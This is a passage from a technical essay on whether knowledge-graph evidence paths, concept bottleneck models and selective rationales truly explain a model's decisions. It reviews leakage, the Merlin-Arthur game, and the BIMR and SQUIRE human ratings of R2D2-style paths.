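where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The mean is 0.9, so the score is $\sigma(1.6) \approx 0.83$. Now replace Campbell and DiCaprio with two people who have nothing to do with acting, each with a coordinate of 0. The score falls to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. Both paths have the form "Mandela has a friend A, and A has dated B". A user who doesn't recognise the names can't tell which of the two would convince the judge.

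This toy judge's score does not depend on the relations, so changing "friend" to "rival" would leave it at 0.83. Most users, however, would see the friendship as the point of the argument.

The coordinate can also contain errors that the path does not show. Suppose the graph wrongly lists a chef as an actor, so that his coordinate is 0.8. If he takes Campbell's place on the path, the score is still 0.83, and a user who checks both hops will find that both are true. The user therefore cannot correct the judge by changing a false hop, which was possible in the Obama example.

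### What the pre-trained embeddings bought

Hildebrandt and colleagues also built a version of R2D2 that uses ready-made TransE embeddings and keeps them fixed during training. They did so because plain R2D2 did poorly on WN18RR, the sparse graph of word meanings. The accuracy figures were:

| | TransE alone | Plain R2D2 | R2D2 with fixed TransE embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 0.690 | 0.726 | 0.804 |
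| FB15k-237 | 0.673 | 0.751 | 0.764 |

The gain on WN18RR is almost 8 percentage points, but the user sees no more evidence than before, since each debate still yields six paths of two hops. The new version differs in its vectors, which TransE had already fitted to the training triples. Much of the gain probably comes from this information, which users can't see. The small gain on FB15k-237 is consistent with this, because that graph is much denser and gave the plain judge much more opportunity to learn useful vectors by itself.

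The gain may also come from the agents. They use embeddings too, and the paper doesn't specify whether they also received the TransE vectors. If they did, they may have found better paths, which is an improvement the user can see. To separate the two effects, one could give the TransE vectors to the agents only, then to the judge only, and compare the gains.

TransE vectors also let the judge estimate the subject even when it is withheld. If subject plus relation is close to object, then subject is close to object minus relation, and the first hop of any path contains both an object and a relation. For example, the opposing path in the Mandela debate starts with "profession, Lawyer". With the invented vectors from above, the judge could subtract "profession" from "Lawyer" to get Mandela's approximate position, (3, −1) − (2, 0) = (1, −1). It could then add "profession" and check whether the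 result lies near "Actor". The path would then serve only to identify Mandela, so any true first hop would work, even one that looks pointless to a reader.

A single network layer can do this arithmetic, but nobody has checked whether the trained judge does. Hildebrandt and colleagues do say they chose TransE because R2D2 can easily exploit its simple relations between entities. The arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, since TransE alone reached only 0.690 on WN18RR.

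### A conjecture without a test

Hildebrandt and colleagues did not test their conjecture. They called the hidden neighbourhoods a partial cause of the puzzling arguments in their workshop paper, and added other possible causes in the conference paper. Agents often have trouble finding good evidence when their side is wrong, and the judge may ignore the later hops, so that agents get no useful reward for choosing them well. This last suggestion fits badly with their account of the Mandela path, because if the judge ignores the second hop, it makes no difference that DiCaprio is an actor.

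Another possible explanation is that the Campbell path was an unlucky draw, since agents pick their hops at random. The paper doesn't give the judge's score for that path.

The conjecture would be fairly easy to test. Hildebrandt and colleagues trained R2D2 in at most four hours on a single machine, and one useful experiment needs no retraining. An engineer could keep the Campbell path unchanged but replace Campbell's vector in the judge's input, first with another actor's vector and then with that of someone who has never acted. If the judge relies on her links to acting, the score should barely change after the first swap and drop after the second. The swaps would have to cover hundreds of paths, and the substitutes should have about as many links as the originals, because the vector of a rarely mentioned entity may be close to noise.

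To test how much the entities matter overall, one could train a judge on relations alone. Its input would show that the subject has a friend who has dated someone, but not who these people are. If it were nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge, the hidden information about entities could not add much to the ordinary judge's accuracy. The relations-only judge would have to be trained from scratch, because blanking out an existing judge's entity vectors would give it inputs unlike any in its training.

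The most direct test would be to delete the neighbouring triples that list Campbell and DiCaprio as actors, retrain R2D2 and check whether the path still persuades the judge. Deleting those two triples would probably not be enough, because film roles and acting awards also mark a person as an actor, so those facts would have to be deleted as well. Retraining changes scores by itself, so the test would also need comparison runs that delete the same number of unrelated facts.

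An easier check would be to train a small classifier to predict people's professions from the judge's vectors. Success would show that the vectors contain this information, but not that the judge uses it.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied a similar problem much more thoroughly in image classifiers. In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts concepts that a person can understand, such as "bone spurs" in an X-ray, and another network predicts the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced the name and found that these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. R2D2's judge is similarly supposed to get information about Mandela only through the paths, and in both systems the network receives numbers where the user sees labels.

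*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) found that the concept predictions did not respond to meaningful parts of the input. Later work calls the problem *information leakage*, meaning that the predicted concepts carry information beyond the concepts themselves. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) ties it to soft labels, which are values between 0 and 1 in place of a plain yes or no. Suppose a user sees "bone spurs: yes" for every value above 0.5. The concept network could learn to output 0.81 for mild arthritis and 0.84 for severe arthritis, and the final network could learn to use the difference.

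*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. During training, the model can learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. When a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

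To measure leakage, they compare how much a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the answer $y$ with how much the true concept $c_i$ reveals:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\; U(\hat{c}_i) - U(c_i)\big), \qquad U(x) = I(x, y)/H(y)$$

$U(x)$ is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that knowing $x$ removes. It equals the mutual information $I(x, y)$, the amount removed, divided by the initial uncertainty $H(y)$. If the true concept removes 30% of the uncertainty and the predicted concept removes 50%, the leakage is 0.2.

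Leakage may not show up in accuracy figures at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a synthetic image dataset, 3dshapes, that differed only in how strongly training enforced the concepts. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should have made no difference because the predictions were already right. One model's accuracy stayed the same, but the other's ended up 67 percentage points below what the true concepts allow, because that model had been using extra information in the decimal values of its concept predictions. The experiment is similar to the vector swap suggested for R2D2, and it shows why such a test is worth running even when a system's accuracy looks good.

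Their findings on the causes of leakage suggest that evidence paths are prone to it. In 14 of 15 comparisons, models leaked more when the list of concepts left out something that the answer depends on. They also leaked more when the numbers representing a concept could hold more information than the concept needed. An R2D2 path has both problems, because two facts rarely settle a claim and 64 numbers can hold far more than a name. Concept models are also trained to tie each value to its label, while nothing in R2D2's training ties Campbell's vector to anything a reader would associate with her name.

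R2D2's judge most closely resembles concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues conclude that these models leak by design. They cite earlier results on a dataset of bird photographs, where removing up to 90% of the annotated concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines a representation as sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Campbell's vector may be sufficient to tell the judge who is on the path, but it is almost certainly not minimal.

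A model can have low leakage without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the CTL score for four kinds of concept model, with one training run for each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts. Similarly, a judge in R2D2 that ignored the paths might produce vectors that appear free of leakage.

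Not everyone thinks leakage is bad. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. For example, a model can't reliably identify reptiles if nobody thought to include "scales". He proposes training models to answer correctly after a person has set all the concepts to their true values, and reports that leakage is then compatible with both accuracy and useful corrections. He also argues that users can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of any model with an incomplete list, whether or not it leaks.

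This last point seems too strong. If a model receives only yes-or-no concepts, its answer follows entirely from what the user sees, even when the answer is wrong. The defence works better for people who mainly want correct answers. An editor who adds facts to a film database may reasonably prefer the R2D2 version with TransE embeddings, even though it uses hidden information. But the defence doesn't help a user who wants to know why Mandela's friendship with Campbell counted as evidence, because a model can respond well to corrections and still base its answers on information she can't see.

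A strict judge for paths would receive only the information shown to the user, perhaps the relations and a printed description of each entity. The WN18RR figures suggest that this would reduce accuracy, at least on sparse graphs. A language model used as the judge would still have information that the path does not show. Its training text probably mentioned Campbell's film roles, for example, and a user could not tell from the path whether they influenced the answer.

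## How training can reward arguments that give people no reason

Hidden information in embeddings probably explains only some of R2D2's odd arguments. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that training also contributes, because agents often have to defend claims for which the graph contains no good evidence and may get no reward for the second hop of a path. Research on other systems that select evidence has found another problem, *label leakage*, in which the choice of evidence reveals the answer regardless of what the evidence contains.

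### Arguing for the wrong side

One published R2D2 debate concerns the false claim that an unnamed film actor is a Calvinist. The most sensible of its six paths goes from the actor to Catholicism and presumably came from the opposing agent. If so, three of the other five came from the supporting agent, but none of the five has anything to do with religion. One runs from the actor to "married" and on to Charo Santos-Concio, who is also married, and the other four concern films that the actor appeared in.

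An agent can't decline to argue. The closest it can come is to stay at the subject's node for both hops, and it will learn to do so only if the judge scores that empty path above the alternatives. REINFORCE compares each reward with a running average, so an agent learns to find the least bad path. Suppose the judge would score the supporting agent's available paths at −1.5, −0.9 and −0.4. All three count against the claim, but training makes the −0.4 path more likely. R2D2 then presents this path as an argument for the claim. A user who doesn't see the judge's score can't tell this path from one that persuaded the judge.

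### Second hops that earn nothing

Hildebrandt and colleagues also noticed that the first hop usually holds most of the relevant information. For example, in one path for the claim that Margaret Thatcher was a Methodist, the first hop links her to the United Kingdom, where she held a government position, and the second links the United Kingdom to the film *X-Men: First Class*, which was released there.

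If the judge ignores second hops, as the researchers suspect, the Thatcher path earns the same reward whether it continues to a film, a city or a monarch. REINFORCE then doesn't train the agent to prefer any of these, and the extra term that rewards variety pushes it towards choosing evenly among them. If a country has links to hundreds of films, the path will often end at a film. There is also no penalty for taking a second hop. The agents used both hops in 54 of the 60 paths that Hildebrandt and colleagues printed for a survey.

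There is some evidence against this explanation. Hildebrandt and colleagues tried paths of one, two and three hops, and two hops gave the best validation results on every graph, which suggests that the second hop contributes something. A hop that looks like filler to a reader may also carry information that the judge can use. In one path about the false claim that a certain musician is a woman, the first hop is that the musician is a composer, and the second is that Miles Davis is a composer too. A reader learns nothing more about the musician from the second hop, but the judge's embedding of Davis may encode that he was a man. An engineer could test whether second hops are filler by replacing each one with a random hop and checking whether accuracy falls.

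### When the choice of evidence gives away the answer

Many systems outside knowledge graphs have a similar design. One network, the selector, picks a few words or pixels from the input, and another, the predictor, has to answer from these alone. The selection then serves as the explanation, which researchers who work on text call a *selective rationale*. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, trace the design to work by Lei and colleagues in 2016. The reasoning behind it is that if the predictor is accurate, the rationale must be informative.

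Suppose a selector reads 100-word film reviews and shows a predictor one word from each, in its original position. The selector works out from the whole review whether it is positive, then picks a word from the first half if it is and from the second half if it isn't. The predictor learns that a word in positions 1 to 50 means "positive", and it will be right whenever the selector is. But a user might see "the" highlighted in a positive review and "was" in a negative one. The predictor relies only on the word's position, so the word itself gives the user no reason to believe the answer.

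Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the usual training objective favours such codes. The two networks train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input with $D$ features, $y$ is the right answer out of $K$ possible ones, and $s$ is a mask that marks the selected features. $m(x,s)$ is the input with the unselected features blanked out, and $R$ is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards short explanations. By the lemma, if the input fully determines the answer and $K \le D$, the best solution selects at most one feature.

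The proof is a counting argument. There are $D$ masks that select one feature and one mask that selects none, for a total of $D+1$. If $K \le D$, each of the $K$ answers can have its own mask. The selector works out the answer and picks the matching mask, and the predictor only has to learn which mask stands for which answer. Selecting more features would raise the penalty without improving accuracy. For the reviews, there are 101 such masks and only two answers. The code with the lowest penalty would show one word from each positive review and nothing from the negative ones.

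The lemma describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. But Jethani and colleagues found that L2X, a popular method of this kind, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy while selecting a single pixel out of 784, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image. Nobody can recognise a digit from one pixel, so the selector must have recognised the digit itself and encoded it in the choice of pixel. With two pixels, there are more than 300,000 possible masks, enough for a selector to encode its confidence as well.

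A selector can also leave out a fact that matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts death among patients with chest pain. If a patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the most informative evidence. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could check the troponin value and show only the appropriate image. The predictor can infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, so the selector can leave troponin out of the explanation even though it matters for every patient.

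### Training the reader on evidence that nobody chose

One way to check a rationale is to blank out the rest of the input, train a new predictor on what remains and measure its accuracy. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that this can reward leakage, because the new predictor may learn the same code from the positions of the blanks.

Jethani and colleagues instead train their evaluator, EVAL-X, on random selections. A coin flip decides whether each feature stays, so the positions of the blanks have nothing to do with the answer, and the evaluator can learn only what the visible features imply. Their explanation method, REAL-X, applies this idea during training. Its predictor learns from random selections only, and its selector learns to pick features that help this predictor. The two can't develop a code, because the predictor never trains on the selector's choices. BASE-X is a control that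 resembles REAL-X but trains both networks together, and INVASE is an earlier method that also does so. The results for handwritten digits were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is about what guessing among ten digits would give. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X averaged a rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the runner-up, BASE-X, averaged 2.29. The gap is large, though only two radiologists did the ranking.

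Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, had used a similar remedy for a teacher network that picks examples from which a student network infers a concept. If the two networks train jointly, the objective is only that the student ends up with the right concept, so any code that achieves this is equally good. The teacher could show a giraffe to mean "dog" and a hippo to mean "Siamese cat". Arbitrary codes like this vastly outnumber codes that keep the examples' ordinary meanings, so the networks settle on a private code.

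Their alternative is to train the student on random examples of each concept, then freeze it and train the teacher to pick examples for it. In one task, the student has to infer a rectangle from points. Because its training points always lie inside the rectangle, the student learns to guess rectangles that contain all the points it is given. The most informative points for such a student are two opposite corners. The teacher learned to give these, and human teachers tend to do the same.

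In another task, the concept was one or more properties of a shape, such as "red". The best strategy is to show two shapes that have nothing else in common, such as a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. The two-step teacher did this 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for a jointly trained teacher. In a third task, the concepts were groups of animals. To teach "ape", a good teacher would show an orangutan and a siamang, because "ape" is the smallest group that contains both. The two-step teacher always chose such pairs, and the jointly trained teacher did so at most 20% of the time. In the last task, the concepts were sets of lines whose lengths cluster around two values, and the two-step teacher learned to show one line from each cluster.

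Milli and colleagues tested two of the tasks on people. Sixty participants saw two lines for each of ten concepts and rated how likely five other lines were to belong. A concept counted as learned only if all five ratings were on the right side of the scale. Participants learned 18% of the concepts from the teacher's examples and 8% from random ones. For the shapes, 80 participants classified new images with 76% accuracy after seeing the teacher's examples and 71% after seeing random ones. Both differences were statistically significant. No participants saw the jointly trained teacher's examples, so the experiments don't measure how much private protocols hurt people.

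Even with the teacher's examples, participants did not learn most of the line concepts. Many apparently assumed that a line between the two lengths they had seen would also belong to the concept, but the student had learned in training that lengths come in two clusters. An example that is ideal for the student may mislead a person with different assumptions. The Campbell path has a similar problem if the judge has learned that friends tend to share a profession and the user hasn't thought of that.

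### A stricter definition of leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, argue that REAL-X still leaks, and they give a formal definition. Let $S$ be the set of features that the selector picked, $x_S$ their values and $y$ the answer. The selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

$$P(y \mid x_S) = P(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector picked exactly } S)$$

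The left side is the probability of an answer given the values of the selected features. The right side is the same probability given also that this selector chose exactly these features. In the review example, the word "the" in position 12 leaves the chance of a positive review at about 50%, but knowing that the selector chose it raises the chance to 100%. *Feature leakage* is defined the same way, with the unselected features in place of the answer.

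Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. This condition is very strict. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "awful", and the selector reads all of it, classifies it as positive and shows "great". A predictor trained on random words will sensibly treat "great" as evidence of a positive review. But the selector would have shown "awful" if the rest of the review had been negative, so its choice depended on words the predictor can't see. This counts as leakage under the definition, even though "great" is a real reason to think the review is positive.

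Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on a small problem with ten yes-or-no features, where they could closely approximate the best accuracy any selector can reach without leakage. REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and TabNet all beat this limit, so all four must leak. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the answer depends on all ten.

Their own method, SUWR, reveals features one step at a time. Each choice depends only on features already revealed, and the method never reverses a choice, so an unselected feature can't influence the selection. However, SUWR has to make its first choice before seeing any features. It was still accurate on one benchmark where a hidden switch determines which features matter. Its area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, was 0.810, compared with 0.748 for REAL-X and 0.818 for a predictor that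 received exactly the right features.

### Adding a hostile prover

Another remedy is to add an opponent. Wäldchen and colleagues credit the idea to Chang and colleagues, who added a hostile selector to the rationale design in 2019. In Wäldchen and colleagues' version, the Merlin-Arthur classifier, a selector called Merlin chooses features to help the predictor, Arthur, classify an input correctly. A second selector, Morgana, chooses features from the same input to make Arthur give the wrong answer. Arthur doesn't know who selected the features, and he may answer "Don't know!".

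Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture contains sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin can show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur will always be right. Morgana can exploit this code by showing the sky from a boat picture, which makes Arthur answer "island". Arthur therefore learns to answer "Don't know!" to both patches, and Merlin has to show something that Morgana can't find in a picture of the other class, such as a sail.

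Two measurable quantities describe how well this works. *Completeness* is how often Merlin gets Arthur to answer correctly, and *soundness* is how often Morgana fails to fool him. Let $C$ be the completeness in the class where Merlin does worse, and $F$ the share of inputs on which Morgana fools Arthur in the class where she does better. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average precision of Merlin's features, which is the probability that another input with the same feature belongs to the same class:

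$$\text{precision} \ge C - \frac{rF}{C + rF/B}, \qquad r = \frac{\kappa}{\alpha}$$

$B$ is the ratio of the class sizes, $\alpha$ compares Morgana's skill at finding features with Merlin's, and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly features cluster in the two classes. If Merlin fails 5% of the time, Morgana succeeds 5% of the time, and $B$, $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are all 1, the precision is at least 90%. If $\kappa$ is 6 instead, the guarantee falls to 71%.

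A large $\kappa$ matters when, for example, one class has six pictures of a single fish and one picture of six fruits, and the other has six pictures of a single fruit and one picture of six fish. Merlin can signal the first class with a fish and the second with a fruit, which fails only for the two crowded pictures. Yet each individual fish appears once in each class, so seeing it gives no evidence about the class. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that the same strategy defeats a remedy from Yu and colleagues (2019), in which a second predictor tries to predict the class from the unselected features. Wäldchen and colleagues can't compute $\kappa$ for realistic datasets and have to assume that it is small.

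The researchers also tested whether the game prevents deliberate deception. Using census data, they trained a classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to show one feature per person, and penalised showing "sex". When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature signalled the person's sex. A rejected woman would have concluded that her working hours were the reason. When the researchers required high soundness, Merlin went back to showing "sex". A heavier penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45%, no better than guessing. The researchers left out marital status and relationship, which correlate so strongly with sex that Merlin could have used them as substitutes.

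The proof covers only two classes, and the experiments used small datasets. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) has since extended the game from raw features to concepts.

### What R2D2's rewards encourage

None of these studies tested R2D2, so its equations are the main evidence on whether its paths leak the answer. They suggest that the agents have no incentive to signal through their paths whether a claim is true. In the systems that Jethani and colleagues studied, the selector gets a higher reward when the predictor is right, so it benefits from signalling the answer. In R2D2, an agent's reward for a path doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, and a supporting agent that signalled that a claim was false would only lower its own reward.

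R2D2 also resembles the Merlin-Arthur game. The supporting agent plays Merlin when the claim is true and Morgana when it is false, and the opposing agent does the reverse. The judge doesn't know whether a path came from Merlin or Morgana. This should discourage misleading conventions, because any path that always persuades the judge will soon appear in support of false claims too.

But the judge trains on the true labels, so it can learn any pattern that predicts them, including the weakness of an argument. Suppose the supporting agent has nothing better than the "married" path for 60 out of 100 false claims and 10 out of 100 true ones. Then 60 of the 70 claims that come with this path are false, or about 86%. The judge will learn to count the path against the claim, although marriage is irrelevant to whether the claim is true. A person may reason in the same way about a lawyer with a feeble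 case, but the path itself contains no reason to doubt the claim.

The agents' rewards discourage this pattern. Once the judge scores the "married" path badly, the supporting agent does better with weak paths that it also uses for true claims, which reveal less about whether a claim is true. If both agents fall back on the same kind of path, it appears about equally often with true and false claims and is no evidence either way. However, the agents have separate networks and may well fall back on different paths.

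In the one-agent test, the judge saw only one side's paths. It accepted far fewer claims when it saw only the opposing agent's paths, so weak opposing paths can't reliably reveal that a claim is true. If they did, the judge would have accepted about as many claims as when it saw both sides. The number changed much less when the judge saw only the supporting agent's paths, which leaves more room for the judge to recognise when that agent has no good paths to show.

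R2D2 also fails the strict test of Oosterhuis and colleagues. An agent compares all the hops available at its current node before choosing one, so its choice depends on facts that the path doesn't show. A weak path therefore suggests that the agent had no stronger one.

Training the judge first offers only partial protection. R2D2's judge starts with nearly random paths, as Milli's student started with random examples, but it then keeps training in alternation with the agents. Milli and colleagues found that training the student first and then both networks jointly made the examples no more interpretable than training jointly from the start. Their networks cooperate, while R2D2's agents compete, so the result may not carry over.

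An experiment modelled on EVAL-X could show how much R2D2's judge relies on the agents' habits in choosing paths. After the first phase, an engineer would copy the judge and keep training the copy on random paths only. Both judges would then classify the same claims from the trained agents' paths. If the copy did almost as well as the original, the content of the paths would be enough to explain the decisions. If it did much worse, the original would probably be relying on how the agents choose, which the user can't see.

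## How people rated the paths and how they decided from them

Researchers have tested evidence paths on people in two ways. Some asked annotators to rate how reasonable each path was, and most paths were rated poorly. Hildebrandt and colleagues asked people to decide from R2D2's paths whether a claim was true, and participants got about 82% of the answers right. The ratings measure plausibility, while the decisions come closer to measuring usefulness, so the results need not conflict. Both methods also have weaknesses that limit what one can conclude from them.

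### Labelling 16 million paths

The largest set of ratings is BIMR, a benchmark that Lv and colleagues built to score models that answer questions such as (Bob Seger, instrument, ?) with an entity and a path. Most earlier papers showed only a few example paths. BIMR's graph has 15,817 entities and 176,524 triples. Most of the entities come from FB15k-237, but the relations come from Wikidata because they are easier to read. The researchers set aside 5% of the triples, about 8,800, for testing. For each of these, they searched the training part of the graph for every path of up to three hops from the subject to the object, and found about 16 million paths in total.

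Nobody could label that many paths, so they dropped the entity names and kept only the relations. For example, one path explains that Sheryl Crow plays the guitar because she is a guitarist and guitarists use guitars. Another explains in the same way that Tom Waits plays the piano. Both become one rule:

$$\text{instrument}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{occupation}(X,A) \wedge \text{uses}(A,Y)$$

This reduced the 16 million paths to 96,019 rules. Each rule gets one score, which applies to all its paths, because Lv and colleagues observed that a path's reasonableness comes mostly from its relations.

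They saved more labour with AnyBURL, a program that mines rules from a graph and gives each a confidence score, roughly how often the rule's conclusion holds when its conditions do. Annotators labelled only the 15,458 rules with a confidence of at least 0.01, which cover about nine-tenths of the paths. Based on samples of 500, rules with lower confidence all got a score of 0.005, and rules that AnyBURL hadn't found all got 0.069.

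For each of the 15,458 rules, the researchers sampled up to ten real paths, 102,694 in total. Annotators saw each path as a picture and marked it reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). Ten annotators labelled each path, and the researchers averaged their scores. The researchers also tried scales with two and four options, but those labels were less accurate.

One rule with a score of 0 infers that a person is in a film's cast because that person is married to the producer. Aditya Chopra produced *Veer-Zaara*, his wife is Rani Mukherjee, and she appears in the film. The conclusion and every fact on the path are true, but the path is not a reason to believe the conclusion.

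The labels are somewhat noisy. The path explaining that Carly Simon plays guitar because she is a guitarist got 0.5, while the same path for Sheryl Crow got 1. Averaging over several paths per rule should reduce some of this noise.

### Most models' paths score poorly

BIMR has three scores. *Path recall* (PR) is the share of test triples for which a model finds at least one path from the subject to the object. *Local interpretability* (LI) is the average rating of the model's best path over only those triples. *Global interpretability* (GI) is the product of the two. If $\text{Cnt}(q)$ is 1 when the model finds a path for test triple $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $S(p_q)$ is the rating of its best path, then

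$$\text{PR} = \frac{\sum_q \text{Cnt}(q)}{\text{number of test triples}}, \qquad \text{LI} = \frac{\sum_q \text{Cnt}(q)\, S(p_q)}{\sum_q \text{Cnt}(q)}, \qquad \text{GI} = \text{PR} \times \text{LI}.$$

The global score is necessary because a model can get a high local score by producing paths only in easy cases. NeuralLP, a rule-learning model, has by far the highest local score but finds a path for only about a tenth of the test triples. The table gives results for a selection of models, with all figures multiplied by 100. For MultiHop and RuleGuider, it shows the version with the best global score.

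| Model | Right answer ranked first | Path recall | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLP | 19.0 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| AnyBURL | 45.9 | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| MINERVA | 37.5 | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| MultiHop | 41.8 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| RuleGuider | 38.8 | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| R2D2 | 36.1 | 7.1 | 31.5 | 2.2 |
| Best path in the graph | – | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

RuleGuider, which rewards an agent for following mined rules, has the best global score, 30.6, among the models that walk through the graph. That is less than half of what a model would get by always choosing the highest-rated path available. AnyBURL scores higher, at 38.0, and ranks the right answer first more often than any walking model.

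Lv and colleagues also labelled paths from MultiHop, which trains its agent by reinforcement learning, and found that more than 60% were unreasonable. The Chuck Connors path is unreasonable because it doesn't support the answer, which is what annotators judge. The model still gets full credit on an accuracy test because the answer is right.

A more accurate model doesn't always give more reasonable paths, so someone choosing a system for its explanations can't rely on accuracy. RuleGuider ranks the right answer first slightly less often than MultiHop, but people find its paths more reasonable. MINERVA beats another version of MultiHop by 13 percentage points on accuracy but has a lower global score.

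The 63.4 in the bottom row means that even a perfect selector would often have to offer a path that people find only partly reasonable, because the graph has nothing better. The problem is worse for some relations than others. Lv and colleagues mention cause of death as a hard one, and one of its rules infers a person's cause of death from their spouse's.

They checked the rule-based shortcut by having annotators rate real paths. For each model, they collected 300 paths that led to the right answer, shuffled all the models' paths together and gave each path to three annotators. They kept only paths on which at least two annotators agreed. The resulting global scores differed from the benchmark's by 1.8 points on average. The largest differences were about 6 points. MINERVA, for instance, rose from 19.8 to 25.3. AnyBURL still scored higher than RuleGuider, 35.9 to 30.1, though the gap was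 smaller than in the table.

### Why R2D2 scored 2.2

R2D2's very poor global score mostly reflects which paths the benchmark counts. BIMR only considers paths that end at the claim's object, and R2D2's rewards don't encourage an agent to go there. BIMR would therefore exclude the path through Campbell and the path that gives Mandela's profession as lawyer, though the latter is a fairly good argument against the claim.

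R2D2's agents reached the object for only 7.1% of the test triples. The local score for those triples was 31.5, in the middle of the range for the walking models, so the global score is 0.071 × 0.315, or about 0.022. But R2D2 ranked the right answer in its top ten for 60.8% of the test triples, so its judge was clearly using paths that the benchmark doesn't count.

Annotators never rated most of R2D2's arguments, so the 2.2 doesn't mean that people found them almost worthless. The 31.5 doesn't establish their overall quality either, because it covers only about 630 test triples, and paths that reach the object are probably more conventional than the rest.

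BIMR would be hard to extend to the remaining paths because it gives the same score to every path with the same relations. For example, the Campbell path would get the same score if it ran through two accountants instead of two actors.

### A path-writing model and its ratings

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *SQUIRE*, trained a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to write a path in response to a question. They compared its paths with those of MINERVA and MultiHop on 100 random questions from FB15k-237. For each question and model, they scored the top path that reached the right answer. The score was 1 if the path was sufficient to deduce the answer, 0.5 if it was only strongly correlated with the answer, and 0 if it was irrelevant or no path reached the answer.

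One path that got 0 was that Arthur Wellesley was male because he was prime minister, as was Pierre Trudeau, who was male. A path that got 0.5 was that Concordia University is in Quebec because it is in Montreal, as is McGill University, which is in Quebec.

On average, MINERVA scored 12.5 out of 100, MultiHop 15.6 and SQUIRE 20.8. Only 2.1% of paths were fully reasonable for each of the older models, compared with 7.3% for SQUIRE. These percentages can't come from exactly 100 questions, but they all fit 96, with 2, 2 and 7 fully reasonable paths. If there were 96 questions, SQUIRE and MultiHop each had 26 partially reasonable paths, and SQUIRE's lead over MultiHop comes entirely from five more fully reasonable ones. That difference is too small to be confident that SQUIRE writes better paths.

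Bai and colleagues also seem to have rated the paths themselves, and they don't mention hiding which model each path came from. In Lv and colleagues' check, the shuffling at least made the model harder for annotators to guess.

The ratings are low partly because the graph often contains no reasonable path. While annotating, Bai and colleagues found none for more than 70% of the questions. SQUIRE can sometimes avoid this problem because it generates paths from what it learned in training and may include a hop that the graph lacks. When it ranked the right answer first on FB15k-237, 85% of its paths consisted entirely of facts in the graph. The other 15% included facts missing from the graph, and a rating of how convincing a path is doesn't establish whether those facts are true.

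### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Lv and colleagues tried replacing their annotators with the confidence scores of mined rules. The resulting global scores were off by 11.8 to 18.5 points on average, depending on which program mined the rules, compared with 1.8 for the annotated version. The substitute did worst on models that walk through the graph, such as MINERVA, which scored 25.3 by direct rating but no more than 5.4 with mined rules. How common or reliable a rule is in a particular graph may not match how sensible people find it.

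More recent work uses language models as raters. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* reports that language models gave its paths an average of 3.9 out of 5 for logical coherence. This score is informative only if people would give similar ones, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Rule2Text* (2025), language models explained knowledge-graph rules in ordinary language, and two model raters agreed moderately with human annotators on whether one model's explanations were correct. A longer 2025 paper with the same main title compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with human annotators on 100 explanations and called the agreement promising.

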